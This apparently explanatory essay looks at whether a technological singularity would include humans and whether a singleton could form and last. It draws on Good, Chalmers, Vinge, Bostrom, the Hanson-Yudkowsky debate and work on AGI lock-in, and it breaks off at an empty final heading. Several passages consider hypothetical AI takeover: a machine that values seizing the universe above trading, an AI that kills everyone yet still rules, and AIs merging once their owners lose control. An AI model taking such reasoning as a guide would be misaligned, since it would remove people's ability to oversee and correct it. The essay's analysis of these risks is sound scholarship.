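# Whether an AI singularity would include humans, and whether a singleton would be benign or malevolent

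## The singularity, the singleton and the ways humans could be included

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves itself, or people improve it, so fast that machines far exceed human ability and the world changes radically. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Either could happen without the other. Many rival machines could surpass human ability together, and a world government could form without superhuman machines. Writers on the future often discuss the two together because a machine far more capable than people, or whoever directs it, might be able to take control of the world. What would then happen to everyone else depends on who is in charge and what they want. Whether humans would be "included" also depends on what the word means, and it can mean at least five different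 things.

### The intelligence explosion

The central argument for a singularity goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a machine that is good enough at design can start designing a better machine. He predicted that an "explosion" would then occur, and that people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and no longer need to work. He thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, and that the important thing was "to give them the aim of serving human beings". Researchers now call this alignment, meaning that an AI's goals match those its makers, or humanity, intend. What its makers intend can differ greatly from what humanity intends. For example, the goals of an AI that faithfully serves the dictator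 who made it may not match anyone else's intentions.

Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could in turn design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

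The philosopher David Chalmers quotes this passage without its condition and restates the reasoning as a chain of premises. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, that AI will be followed soon by AI+, and AI+ soon by AI++, so there will be AI++ before too long. He qualifies every step with "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further ones, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or active prevention. Active prevention now has prominent backers, including Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei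 (2026) asks for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the current name for Good's process.

Chalmers calls superintelligence "AI++" and defines it more strictly than is usual. The usual definition is an AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

How explosive the process would be depends on how much each generation of machines improves on the last. Chalmers gives an example that combines Good's argument with the steady doubling of computer speed. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own working time to design a successor that runs twice as fast and is 10 per cent more intelligent. The first successor takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months. After *n* generations, the elapsed time is 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years, speed has grown by a factor of 2ⁿ and intelligence by a factor of 1.1ⁿ. Ten generations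 fit into just under four years and yield machines about a thousand times faster and 2.6 times as intelligent. Mathematically, infinitely many generations fit into four years. Chalmers grants that this is physically impossible and claims only that speed and intelligence might both go far beyond the human level, since human brains are unlikely to be near the limit of what physics allows.

The conclusion depends heavily on each gain staying at 10 per cent. If each gain were half the size of the one before it (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above its starting point, however many generations followed. Good's reasoning implies that a better designer would produce a better design, but not how much better. It also assumes that intelligence is a single thing that one can compare across systems. Chalmers assumes this for simplicity and admits that one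 might question it.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the word "singularity" to a wide audience. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) used it for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, a point at which "our models must be discarded". Vinge compared the change to the rise of humankind. Animals adapt at about the pace of natural selection, but people can work through possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought superhuman minds would open a similar gap between themselves and people. He saw four routes to such minds: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up along with their users, brain-computer links so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Only the first route leaves people out of the superhuman mind altogether.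 Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees people as the main beneficiaries of the singularity. The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, defines it as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil relies less than Good on one machine that redesigns itself and more on long exponential trends, especially the falling price of computation. He expects those trends to end in a merger, with "no distinction, post-Singularity, between human and machine". In the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he describes layers of virtual neurons in the cloud that extend the brain. He adds that "singularity" is a metaphor and that rates of change will stay finite. In an interview with Science Friday, *'The Singularity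 Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he kept to his earlier dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity.

AI developers now speak of the singularity as close. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, claimed in July 2026 that it had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). But in December he said humanity was only "on the eve" of it, as Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) judged that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. There is no agreed threshold for checking such statements, and Sanders notes that many researchers doubt a fast takeoff is close, because of limits on computing power and energy and the complexity of the real world.

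### What it could mean to include humans

In Kurzweil's account, humans are included by becoming part of the machines. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published on November 30, 2026, states as a core belief that AI should ensure people stay in control. Vinge's best hope was that humans would become their own successors, and that anyone who chose to remain unaltered would get "benign treatment". Merger, control and kind treatment are different ways of including humans, as are mere survival and ownership.

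Staying alive is the least demanding of the five, though it can mean that the species survives or that its individual members do. A few thousand people in a reserve would keep the species going after nearly everyone had died.

Living well requires health, comfort, company and something worth doing, in addition to survival. Vinge thought physical extinction might not be the most frightening possibility. He imagined minds of roughly human ability working as components of larger systems, some so single-mindedly devoted to their task that a person like them would be put in a mental hospital today. He wrote that these minds might not be flesh-and-blood humans, but they might be the closest thing to humans left.

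Owning resources means holding a recognised claim on the inputs used to produce goods and services: labour, capital, land, energy and computing power. People without such a claim can still live well on what others choose to give them, as children do. People can also own a lot but have little say in decisions, like small shareholders in a company whose founders hold most of the votes.

Holding authority means being able to make or overrule decisions, whether private or collective. Someone may have only private authority, choosing a home, a partner and a religion quite freely under laws that no human helped make.

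Humans could join the machines by enhancing their brains with technology or uploading their minds to computers. Philosophers dispute whether an upload would be the same person as the original. Some people might not join, and a reader of Vinge's draft warned him that amplifying the intelligence of individuals creates "a rather sinister elite".

These meanings differ most clearly in the case of people who are comfortable but have no say. In his most hopeful scenario, Vinge suggests in passing that unaltered humans might even receive "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Such people would be alive and well looked after, and might hold title to property, but they would mistakenly believe they were in charge.

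Humans could also stay in charge and be worse off. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. A world that acted on this pledge might keep its authority but go without cures and wealth that superintelligence could have brought.

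Alignment does not settle who has authority either. In another passage that Faisal quotes, the OpenAI statement warns that even a perfectly aligned AI, if vastly beyond human understanding, "may also be beyond our control". People under such a machine might get everything they wanted while it stayed aligned. If its goals later drifted, or if people came to regret what they had asked for, they might have no way to correct it.

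### Chalmers's four outcomes

Chalmers finds four options for humans in a world with AI+ or AI++: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Under isolation, humans survive but have little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one or the other lives in a virtual world. Under inferiority, humans share a world with the machines and interact with them as inferiors. Under integration, humans become superintelligent themselves.

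He prefers integration. He thinks isolation would blind people to cultural and technological progress elsewhere. Inferiority threatens to make human lives less significant, and it may be unworkable because the machines would almost certainly function enormously faster than people. He allows that inferiority might be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but he would still much rather be their peer.

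His options sort futures by contact and relative ability, so they match the five meanings of inclusion only loosely.

| Outcome | Alive | Living well | Owning resources | Holding authority | Joining the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No | No | No | No |
| Isolation | Yes | Possible | Within the human enclave | Within the enclave, while the machines leave it alone | No |
| Inferiority | Yes | Possible | Possible | Doubtful | No |
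| Integration | Yes, if the enhanced or uploaded person is still the same person | Likely | Possible | Possible, as peers | Yes |

Inferiority covers by far the widest range of lives. It includes people contentedly cared for by a kind machine, investors living on machine-made dividends, and forced labourers. It also includes a future in which people give orders to systems more able than they are, which is roughly what OpenAI hopes for in its statement. That arrangement is not absurd in itself, since elected ministers direct experts who know far more than they do. The practical obstacle, which Chalmers raises, is speed. A supervisor who needs a day to understand what a machine decides in a second can check only a tiny sample of its decisions. Altman's reply, in the interview that Sanders reports, leans towards integration. He said the limit on how far machines may outstrip people need not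 be a "forever limit", because people will get smarter.

Several of these outcomes could also happen at once. Some people might merge with machines while others lived in an enclave and the rest lived as dependants. Chalmers writes about what "we" would become, which obscures the possibility that people would fare very differently from one another.

### One agency at the top

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". In his definition, the agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. In a multipolar world, by contrast, several independent powers, human or artificial, remain at the top level.

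"Agency" has a very broad meaning here. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. A friendly superintelligent machine would be one if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. An uploaded human mind would also be one if it became superintelligent and dominated the world.

Two of Bostrom's examples have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values, and those values, together with everyone who holds them, make up the agency. They have to converge on aims that people can pursue jointly, because two people who each put their own survival above everything else have the same values in a sense, but will fight over the last seat in a lifeboat.

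The other example is a moral code that enforces itself by telling its followers to treat one another better than outsiders. In a simple model, suppose that a person loses *c* by following the code and would gain *b* if the entire population gave them preferential treatment. If a share *s* of the population already follows the code, joining brings a benefit of about *s* × *b*, so joining is worthwhile once *s* exceeds *c*/*b*. The code therefore needs believers until it reaches that share, after which self-interest brings in everybody else. The mechanism works only if followers can monitor one another and enforce compliance. Bostrom adds that the code must be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of world society, which a rule against theft alone would hardly do.

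A singleton need not be uniform. It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could choose its course. Some singletons would resemble a large human bureaucracy that is rigid, unimaginative and eager to expand, but Bostrom cautions against assuming that all would. He groups such different arrangements under one name because they can all solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

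### Hard cases

By Bostrom's definition, a government that rules the whole Earth is not a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lie within its reach. Yet he allows many singletons in one universe, provided that distance keeps them out of causal contact. The relevant "world" is therefore everything that can affect everything else, and its extent changes with technology. A world government could stop being a singleton without any change on Earth if a colony declared independence or a distant civilisation built a fast enough ship.

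Today's United Nations has neither power. It cannot tax the world's population or redraw borders on its own authority, and any of the five permanent members of its Security Council can veto action against itself, so states remain at the top level. Bostrom describes the United Nations and the League of Nations as the most ambitious efforts to date at "limited forms of world government".

Two superpowers with an enforced treaty are harder to classify, because the answer depends on who enforces it. If each side keeps its own forces and deters cheating by threatening to retaliate, the world is multipolar, since either could break the treaty and continue as an independent power, though it would face retaliation. If the two instead build a joint inspectorate, perhaps an AI system, which controls both arsenals and which neither side can overpower or switch off alone, this body, together with the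 procedure by which the two governments instruct it, could defeat a challenge from anyone, including its founders. It would then have the power to prevent threats. Whether it also controlled the major features of its domain would depend on the treaty's scope. A body that controlled only weapons, while the two governments kept control of taxes and borders, probably would not qualify. Bostrom sets no threshold for how much control is enough. An inspectorate of this kind could become a singleton gradually as its remit grew, and the two governments might disagree about when it had become one.

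An AI enforcer can be a singleton even if nobody notices it, because the definition depends on what the agency can do rather than how often it does it. Bostrom describes a superintelligent machine that is virtually undetectable in daily life and merely upholds certain background conditions, for example by guaranteeing security. People under such a machine could have rival states, contested elections and an active foreign policy. They could believe they lived in a multipolar world, and might find out otherwise only by trying something the machine would not permit.

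The number of powers at the top and the fate of humans can vary independently. An AI that had killed everyone could still be a singleton. LessWrong's *Singleton*, an entry in the wiki of an online forum on rationality and AI, states explicitly that a singleton need not support a civilisation and may obliterate one on coming to power. "World order" is an awkward term for an empty planet, but the AI would still be a single agency at the top, with nothing threatening it and control over its territory. If two rival AIs outlived humanity, the world would be multipolar. If a single AI killed everyone with a virus and then broke down, there would be no singleton, because no agency would remain.

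### World governments, hegemons and decisive leads

In Bostrom's account, a world government in the ordinary sense can be one of many types of singleton. A self-enforcing moral code could be another, even without any government. A government of Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent colonies nearby.

A hegemon is the strongest power among several. It may set the rules of trade and win most disputes, but the others can still arm themselves, form alliances against it or wait for it to decline. It becomes a singleton only when such resistance becomes impossible. After the Cold War, the United States had no equal in conventional military strength, but Russia and China kept nuclear weapons that it could not safely ignore.

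A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world if it chooses. Bostrom writes of a "decisive lead", which an agency might gain through a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. A singleton forms when the holder uses this lead to stop others from catching up. A holder that declined to do so would not create a singleton, and might lose its advantage once rivals had copied the technology. A singleton can also form without anyone having had such a lead, through a treaty or a convergence of values.

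None of these distinctions concerns welfare, freedom or justice. Bostrom writes that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral", and his examples include both a democratic republic and a dictatorship. A singleton is benign if humans survive under it, live well and keep as much say over their lives as a given account requires. Harmful singletons differ in motive. The controller may want to hurt or dominate people, may profit from doing so, or may give their welfare no weight. Accounts disagree about how much say a benign singleton must leave to people. An unnoticed machine that kept everyone safe and rich while overruling them on major decisions would satisfy someone who asks only for survival and comfort, but it would fail the standard that Altman and Brockman set.

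The two powers in the definition also don't determine how long a singleton would last. Bostrom says surveillance and other security technologies might make one permanent. He thinks life from Earth will more likely than not eventually form some kind of singleton.

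## Whether a singleton would form and last

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he thinks it more likely true than not. He sets no date, which makes the claim easier to satisfy than it sounds. If the chance of a singleton forming were 1 per cent in every century, the probability that one had formed would pass 50 per cent after 69 centuries and keep rising towards certainty. A thousand years of rival powers would hardly count against the hypothesis. It would be false if intelligent life died out first, and could be false if the chance per century fell towards zero, perhaps because people had spread too far apart for anyone to rule them all.

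The broad definition of a singleton also makes it easier to argue that one will form. In the comments on *Singletons Rule OK* (2008), a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a reader objected that if a shared moral code can be a singleton, humanity already lives in one. Whether a particular state, company or machine could take control of the world in the coming decades is a much narrower question, and the answer depends on how it would do so.

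### The trend towards larger political units

Bostrom's historical reason for expecting a singleton is that people have organised themselves on an ever larger scale. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and there are now also multinational organisations and regional alliances. If this trend continues to its limit, the result will be a singleton.

History has not moved steadily toward a single world authority. *The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023), an article on AI and the future of war, points out that in more than 40 centuries no empire, ideology or group has brought all of civilisation under one authority, and none has endured. The number of states has also grown. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because colonial empires broke up.

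The last step, to a world state, may also differ from the earlier ones. Small units often merged because a larger neighbour threatened or conquered them, but a world state would have no neighbour. The trend could therefore stop at two or three large rival blocs. Zweibelson attributes the past failures to limited human intelligence, since no leader or group has been able to decide for everyone without serious mistakes. If he is right, machines might overcome that limit, but then the machines would be the reason to expect a singleton, and the trend would give little further reason to expect one.

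### A technological lead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that whether anyone gains a lead large enough to take control of the world (a "decisive strategic advantage") depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to superintelligence (the "takeoff"). If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, two projects are unlikely to go through it at the same time, and the first will probably gain a decisive advantage. If it lasts decades, other projects have time to copy, buy or steal what the leader knows. If it lasts some months or a few years, the first project may or may not gain a decisive advantage.

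Because capability compounds, faster growth turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of the next. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 2^(3/12), or about 1.2, times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 2³, or 8, times as capable. If it doubles every week, the factor is more than 8,000.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimated that, as of early 2025, AI was advancing as if developers multiplied their training computation by more than 30 each year. This estimate combines larger training runs, better algorithms and improvements made after training. At that rate, a three-month lead is equivalent to having about 2.3 times as much training computation. Computation is only a proxy for ability, however, and nobody knows how much military or scientific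 advantage that would bring. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. A three-month lead would then equal at least two and a half years of progress at the pace of the last century. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, and it did not take control of the world. A lead of this size would be dangerous, but it would be decisive only if progress were considerably faster or if the technology were more useful for conquest than a small stock of atomic bombs.

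Leads may also be short. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, gives reasons to expect many powerful AIs, including narrow gaps between competitors, physical limits on hardware, and the possibility that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns. A leader also has to stay ahead of open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can run and build on because their developers publish the trained models. But comparisons of released models can understate a lead, because a developer can keep its best system for its own use.

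*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the best-known argument on the subject, a series of blog posts from late 2008 about whether one small project could improve an AI so fast that it overtook everyone. The debate started with an imaginary company that Robin Hanson, an economist, called UberTool. The company owns a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It sells almost nothing and keeps its improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

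The nearest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team showed the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without displacing much. Hanson thought this happened because most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, however good their few key ideas are.

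Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because his tools did not change the human brain. Science and writing give people better tools for thinking, but the brain itself has stayed the same since before farming. An AI that could redesign itself completely would have no such fixed part. He illustrated the difference with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at a constant speed *c*, the distance covered is *x* = *ct*. If its speed is proportional to the distance covered, so that d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, the distance grows exponentially. He expected that an AI would either be too weak to improve itself and stay at the same level, or be above a certain threshold and take off.

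The obvious objection is that each improvement might be much harder than the last. Yudkowsky replied that selection pressure on human ancestors was roughly constant, and that each further gain in intelligence did not seem to need exponentially more time. He admitted that this was reasoning by analogy. It also rests on a single case, and evolution up to the human brain is weak evidence of how hard it is to go further.

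Hanson asked what makes the winner of a technological contest win by a lot. He thought the lead grows when resources are unequal, when earlier wins make later ones easier, and when designs depend on a few crucial choices. It shrinks when information leaks, standards are shared, and competitors depend on suppliers. The first successful form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of its competitors, but farming and industry spread far more evenly, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily. He also thought that people who imagine a local takeover forget how much each part of a modern economy relies on the rest. An AI company relies on other firms for chips and electricity, and would have to do without them before it could defeat everyone.

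Later events have supported part of each view. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering and that this is arguably an early stage of the self-improving loop. But many companies run such loops at once, with similar methods and often the same suppliers, which resembles Hanson's economy much more than it does UberTool.

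The two also disagreed about whether talking about a decisive lead is dangerous. Hanson warned that a total war exists as soon as a substantial group believes it does, so calling a technology "winner take all" can make it so. Yudkowsky thought this was true only of some technologies. If progress is smooth, nobody wins everything, even if nobody shares. If it is somewhat steep, one party pulls far ahead unless the parties share, and in that case fear can create the war. If progress has cliffs, a single discovery lets one party take over, however much it shared before. He put nanotechnology in the steep category and AI among the cliffs.

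In the comments on *Singletons Rule OK*, Hanson wrote that he might not mind a singleton if people could choose the kind they wanted, but was wary of the total war it might take to create one. Yudkowsky objected that he had spoken only of large local jumps in capability, and that it was Hanson who had inferred total war from them. A reader suggested that Hanson was thinking of the years after the first software copies of human brains, when no group need dominate, while Yudkowsky was thinking of the singularity itself. Both could be right if there were a long gap between the two.

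An actor with a decisive advantage does not have to use it. *Superintelligence* lists reasons why a human organisation might hold back: it may not want unlimited power, it may be unsure that the plan would work, and its members have to agree. A machine that valued each additional star as much as the first would have fewer such reasons. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky gave such a machine 10 units of value for trading and 1,000 for taking over the universe. These numbers illustrate his assumption but are not evidence for it.

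It may also be hard to know who has a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can reach opposite conclusions about which is stronger. Some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even by a superintelligence, and others expect spying to make any lead short-lived. Nuclear deterrence is probably the hardest obstacle to forming a singleton this way, since a rival that is far behind in AI can still destroy cities until someone finds a reliable way to stop it.

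### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone. Suppose a country produces 25 per cent of world output, or one unit for every three produced elsewhere. If its economy grows by 30 per cent a year and the others by 3 per cent, the ratio of its output to theirs rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, every year. After *t* years the ratio is (1/3) × 1.26ᵗ. The country out-produces the rest of the world combined in just under five years and passes 90 per cent of world output, a ratio of nine to one, in about 14 years.

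The difference in growth rates has to last, though. If the other countries copy the technology after five years and then also grow by 30 per cent a year, the leader's share stops rising at about 52 per cent. If they instead grow by 20 per cent a year from the start, the leader needs about 41 years to reach 90 per cent.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that a lasting difference might arise once machines can do both mental and physical work. Output can then buy more labour, which produces more output, so larger economies grow faster. In the paper's simplest model, an economy of initial size *Y*₀ follows *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *k* is a constant. If two economies start with 60 and 40 per cent of total output and do not trade, then by the time the larger has grown sevenfold, the smaller has grown only 2.3-fold,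 and the larger has 82 per cent of the total. The formula reaches infinity in finite time, so it can describe only a phase of growth, but that phase may be long enough to matter. Forethought says output would have to double every couple of years or faster for this to happen.

Trade changes the result, because countries that trade grow as one unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it went alone, the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output, unless it can keep its technology to itself, as the leader in the 14-year example must. Forethought thinks the United States might pass half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and if the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's rose eightfold, the United States would have about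 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

No country makes everything that growth requires, and advanced chips depend on steps in many countries. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut everybody's output to a third. A government that expected to dominate the world afterwards might accept this loss, or threaten to end trade to get better terms.

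Copying is a more serious obstacle to a singleton. Followers can adopt what leaders have to discover, which is how Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for decades. Forethought notes that even the announcement of OpenAI's o1 model, with a graph of how its performance rose with computation, made such systems much easier to reproduce. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. Their systems would then help German workers, for example, build robots in German factories, and the next generation of robots would start out in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid many of its companies' most profitable sales. Forethought thinks a bloc of countries might impose such limits on authoritarian rivals, as export controls on AI chips already do in part,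 or a small group might impose them after seizing power in a coup.

Members of a winning bloc also have to worry that a smaller bloc will form among them. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy, 51 of them can band together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this might refuse to join the first bloc, although a single country with a working government can stop its own provinces from breaking away.

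Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that used a temporary lead to claim most of the rest could keep its share even after technology stopped improving and other countries caught up. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of output could take much more than 60 per cent of these resources.

Even a company might come to own more physical capital than the rest of the world. Suppose it had a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world had about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought at first thought such fast growth unlikely soon after human-level AI, but later added that it had become more plausible because the company might already have rapidly improved its software. The company would still need the government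 not to intervene.

Forethought deliberately leaves out military action, which in practice might decide whether a singleton forms. In the 14-year example, the rest of the world has the larger economy for almost five years, long enough for worried governments to cut off materials, sabotage data centres or attack. Economic growth makes it easier to imagine a singleton forming without a war, but the countries falling behind would have to let it happen.

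### Agreement

States could also create a singleton on purpose. Bostrom expects support for one to grow if separate states prove unable to deal with some dangers and people take those dangers more seriously. A catastrophe could speed this up, as the world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. But the strongest states could ignore both organisations, which is a reason to doubt that this route would work.

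Emerj's *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton* quotes Hanson's objection that "coordination is just very hard". He says civilisation is slowly getting better at it, but not fast enough for AIs to coordinate easily on a global scale. States would have to give up the means to resist a new authority before they could be sure who would control it. States that expected to win a race would have the least reason to sign an agreement, unless all of them agreed before anyone knew who would win. Bostrom accepts that "enlightened resistance" might prevent a singleton if the drawbacks outweighed the benefits.

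Technology could make agreement easier or harder. Bostrom suggests that surveillance and reliable lie detection would help a singleton form, while cryptography might hinder strong central control. Rendall and colleagues add that AI could monitor arms treaties and might let countries make commitments they cannot break. This would remove one of the main reasons treaties fail, though the parties would have to trust the AI monitors.

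The AIs might also merge. Emerj gives the example of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects would do better if both kept silent, but each does better by betraying the other. If the two became one agent, there would be nobody to betray. James Hughes, whom Emerj interviewed, thought it unlikely that a Chinese government AI would merge with one from Google or Russia. Their owners would presumably object, so such a merger is plausible mainly after the owners have lost control.

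### What AI researchers once expected

Hanson and Hughes were answering a survey in which Emerj, a market research firm, asked 32 people it describes as AI researchers with doctorates whether AI would unite or fragment as it developed. About 58 per cent expected it to stay fragmented, 21 per cent expected it to unite, and 21 per cent said neither or both. Those who expected fragmentation most often cited competition between companies and countries. Most of those who expected unity thought it would come in the near or medium term. Nobody who expected AI to improve by slow "creep" foresaw a single intelligence, which is consistent with Bostrom's view of slow takeoffs.

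In Emerj's *After the Singularity, Will Humans Matter?*, 63 per cent of respondents said people would keep a role, 33 per cent said it could go either way, and one person said humans would become irrelevant. Some respondents expected people to direct AI as a tool, others expected them to find a niche among many kinds of intelligence, and Hanson pictured them as rich capitalists who spend from a distance.

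The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It is undated, but its forecasts begin in 2021. The percentages are consistent with 24 answers to the question about unity (split 14, 5 and 5) and 27 to the question about humans (17, 9 and 1), so one answer could change a result by about four percentage points. At least one of the "AI researchers", Hanson, was an economist. Some who expected fragmentation thought AI would remain a collection of narrow specialists because skill in one field would not transfer to others. That argument is much weaker now that single models write software, prove theorems and hold conversations, while the argument from competition remains stronger.

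### Whether a singleton would last

If a singleton has a 1 per cent chance of forming in any century without one, and a 4 per cent chance of collapsing in any century with one, the world will be under a singleton about a fifth of the time in the long run. A singleton could be permanent only if its chance of collapse fell almost to zero. Human governments have a much higher chance of collapse, because rulers die, successors quarrel and officials stop believing in the founders' aims.

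Such permanence is usually called lock-in. *What is lock-in?*, an essay that compares definitions, includes one by the physicist Jess Riedel. On his definition, the values of a singleton based on artificial general intelligence (AGI) are locked in if they do not change over time. AGI is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The lock-in is global if it applies to all life that originated on Earth. A singleton alone does not guarantee lock-in, since a world republic might change its values at every election.

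For some time, little detailed work supported the idea of lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his argument that this century could shape the very long-term future, and describes his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman then made a detailed technical case for it in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). They conclude that an AGI-based institution could pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

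One argument that a singleton could last is that computers could preserve its values and AGI could carry them out. Computers can keep digital information without error by holding several copies, comparing them and repairing any that differ. A singleton could store a detailed record of someone's values this way, or even a working emulation of a person's mind, which it could consult about cases its founders never foresaw. AGI systems would carry out these values in place of officials, who age and die. The singleton could test these systems, have them monitor one another and use earlier copies to restore any that had changed. It would also need enough power to defend itself, which it would have if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. The whole argument depends on people being able to build AGI that reliably pursues a chosen goal, which is its least secure assumption.

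The step about storage is strong. Suppose an institution keeps ten copies of its records in different places and replaces lost copies every year. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in any year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. Over a trillion years, the chance is about one in a hundred million. But this calculation assumes that the losses are independent, and a war or a flaw shared by every copy could destroy all ten at once.

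Values can drift even if the record of them never changes, because someone has to apply it. Judges disagree about constitutions whose text has stayed the same for centuries. Consulting a stored copy of the founder's mind helps, but the copy has to learn about a new situation before judging it, and what it learns can change its values. The institution could restart the copy each time and teach it only what it needed to know, but would then depend on whoever chose what to teach. It therefore seems much more feasible to lock in a few simple aims, such as keeping one group in power, than a rich moral outlook.

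Internal rivals are a smaller problem for machines than for people. Copies of one system with the same goals have no obvious reason to fight over succession, though if they all shared a weakness, an intruder who defeated one could defeat them all. One commenter on *Singletons Rule OK* feared that a tyrant would sooner or later seize any singleton and that, with complete control over matter, there would be little hope of freedom afterwards. Another replied that the saying about power corrupting is about humans, and that a well-built AI need not share this weakness. That addresses the worry about the machine but not the risk of people gaining control of it, and the second commenter conceded that trusting the humans who set it up "is not simple".

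Earthquakes, asteroid strikes and similar shocks mainly threaten an institution with everything in one place. One that had spread to other planets could probably survive them all. Alien civilisations are harder to plan for because the institution would never have met them. Another commenter in the thread argued that a civilisation without rivals would grow lazy and that aliens would easily destroy it. A superintelligent institution could foresee this and keep up its defences.

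Distance limits what a singleton can control. Sending a message and getting a reply would take more than eight years for the nearest star and about 200,000 years across the galaxy. A singleton could not direct colonies that far away from day to day, so it would have to give them fixed values before they left and hope that these survived. Their survival would depend partly on how many times the colonies copy themselves. A commenter pointed out that few rounds of copying would be needed. If each colony founds one more at every step, about 75 doublings are enough to reach every star in the observable universe. The colonies would therefore have less opportunity to evolve than the distances suggest, though a careless copying process could still go wrong in 75 steps.

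One argument in the same thread is that a singleton is more reversible than its alternatives, because it can dissolve itself, whereas nobody can recall a wave of competing colonists. A singleton could dissolve itself only if its values allowed it and it acted before its colonies were out of reach. The expansion of the universe will eventually leave distant galaxies unable to contact one another. By Bostrom's definition, a singleton that had settled those galaxies would then have become many singletons, each perhaps still following its original instructions.

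## The case for a singleton

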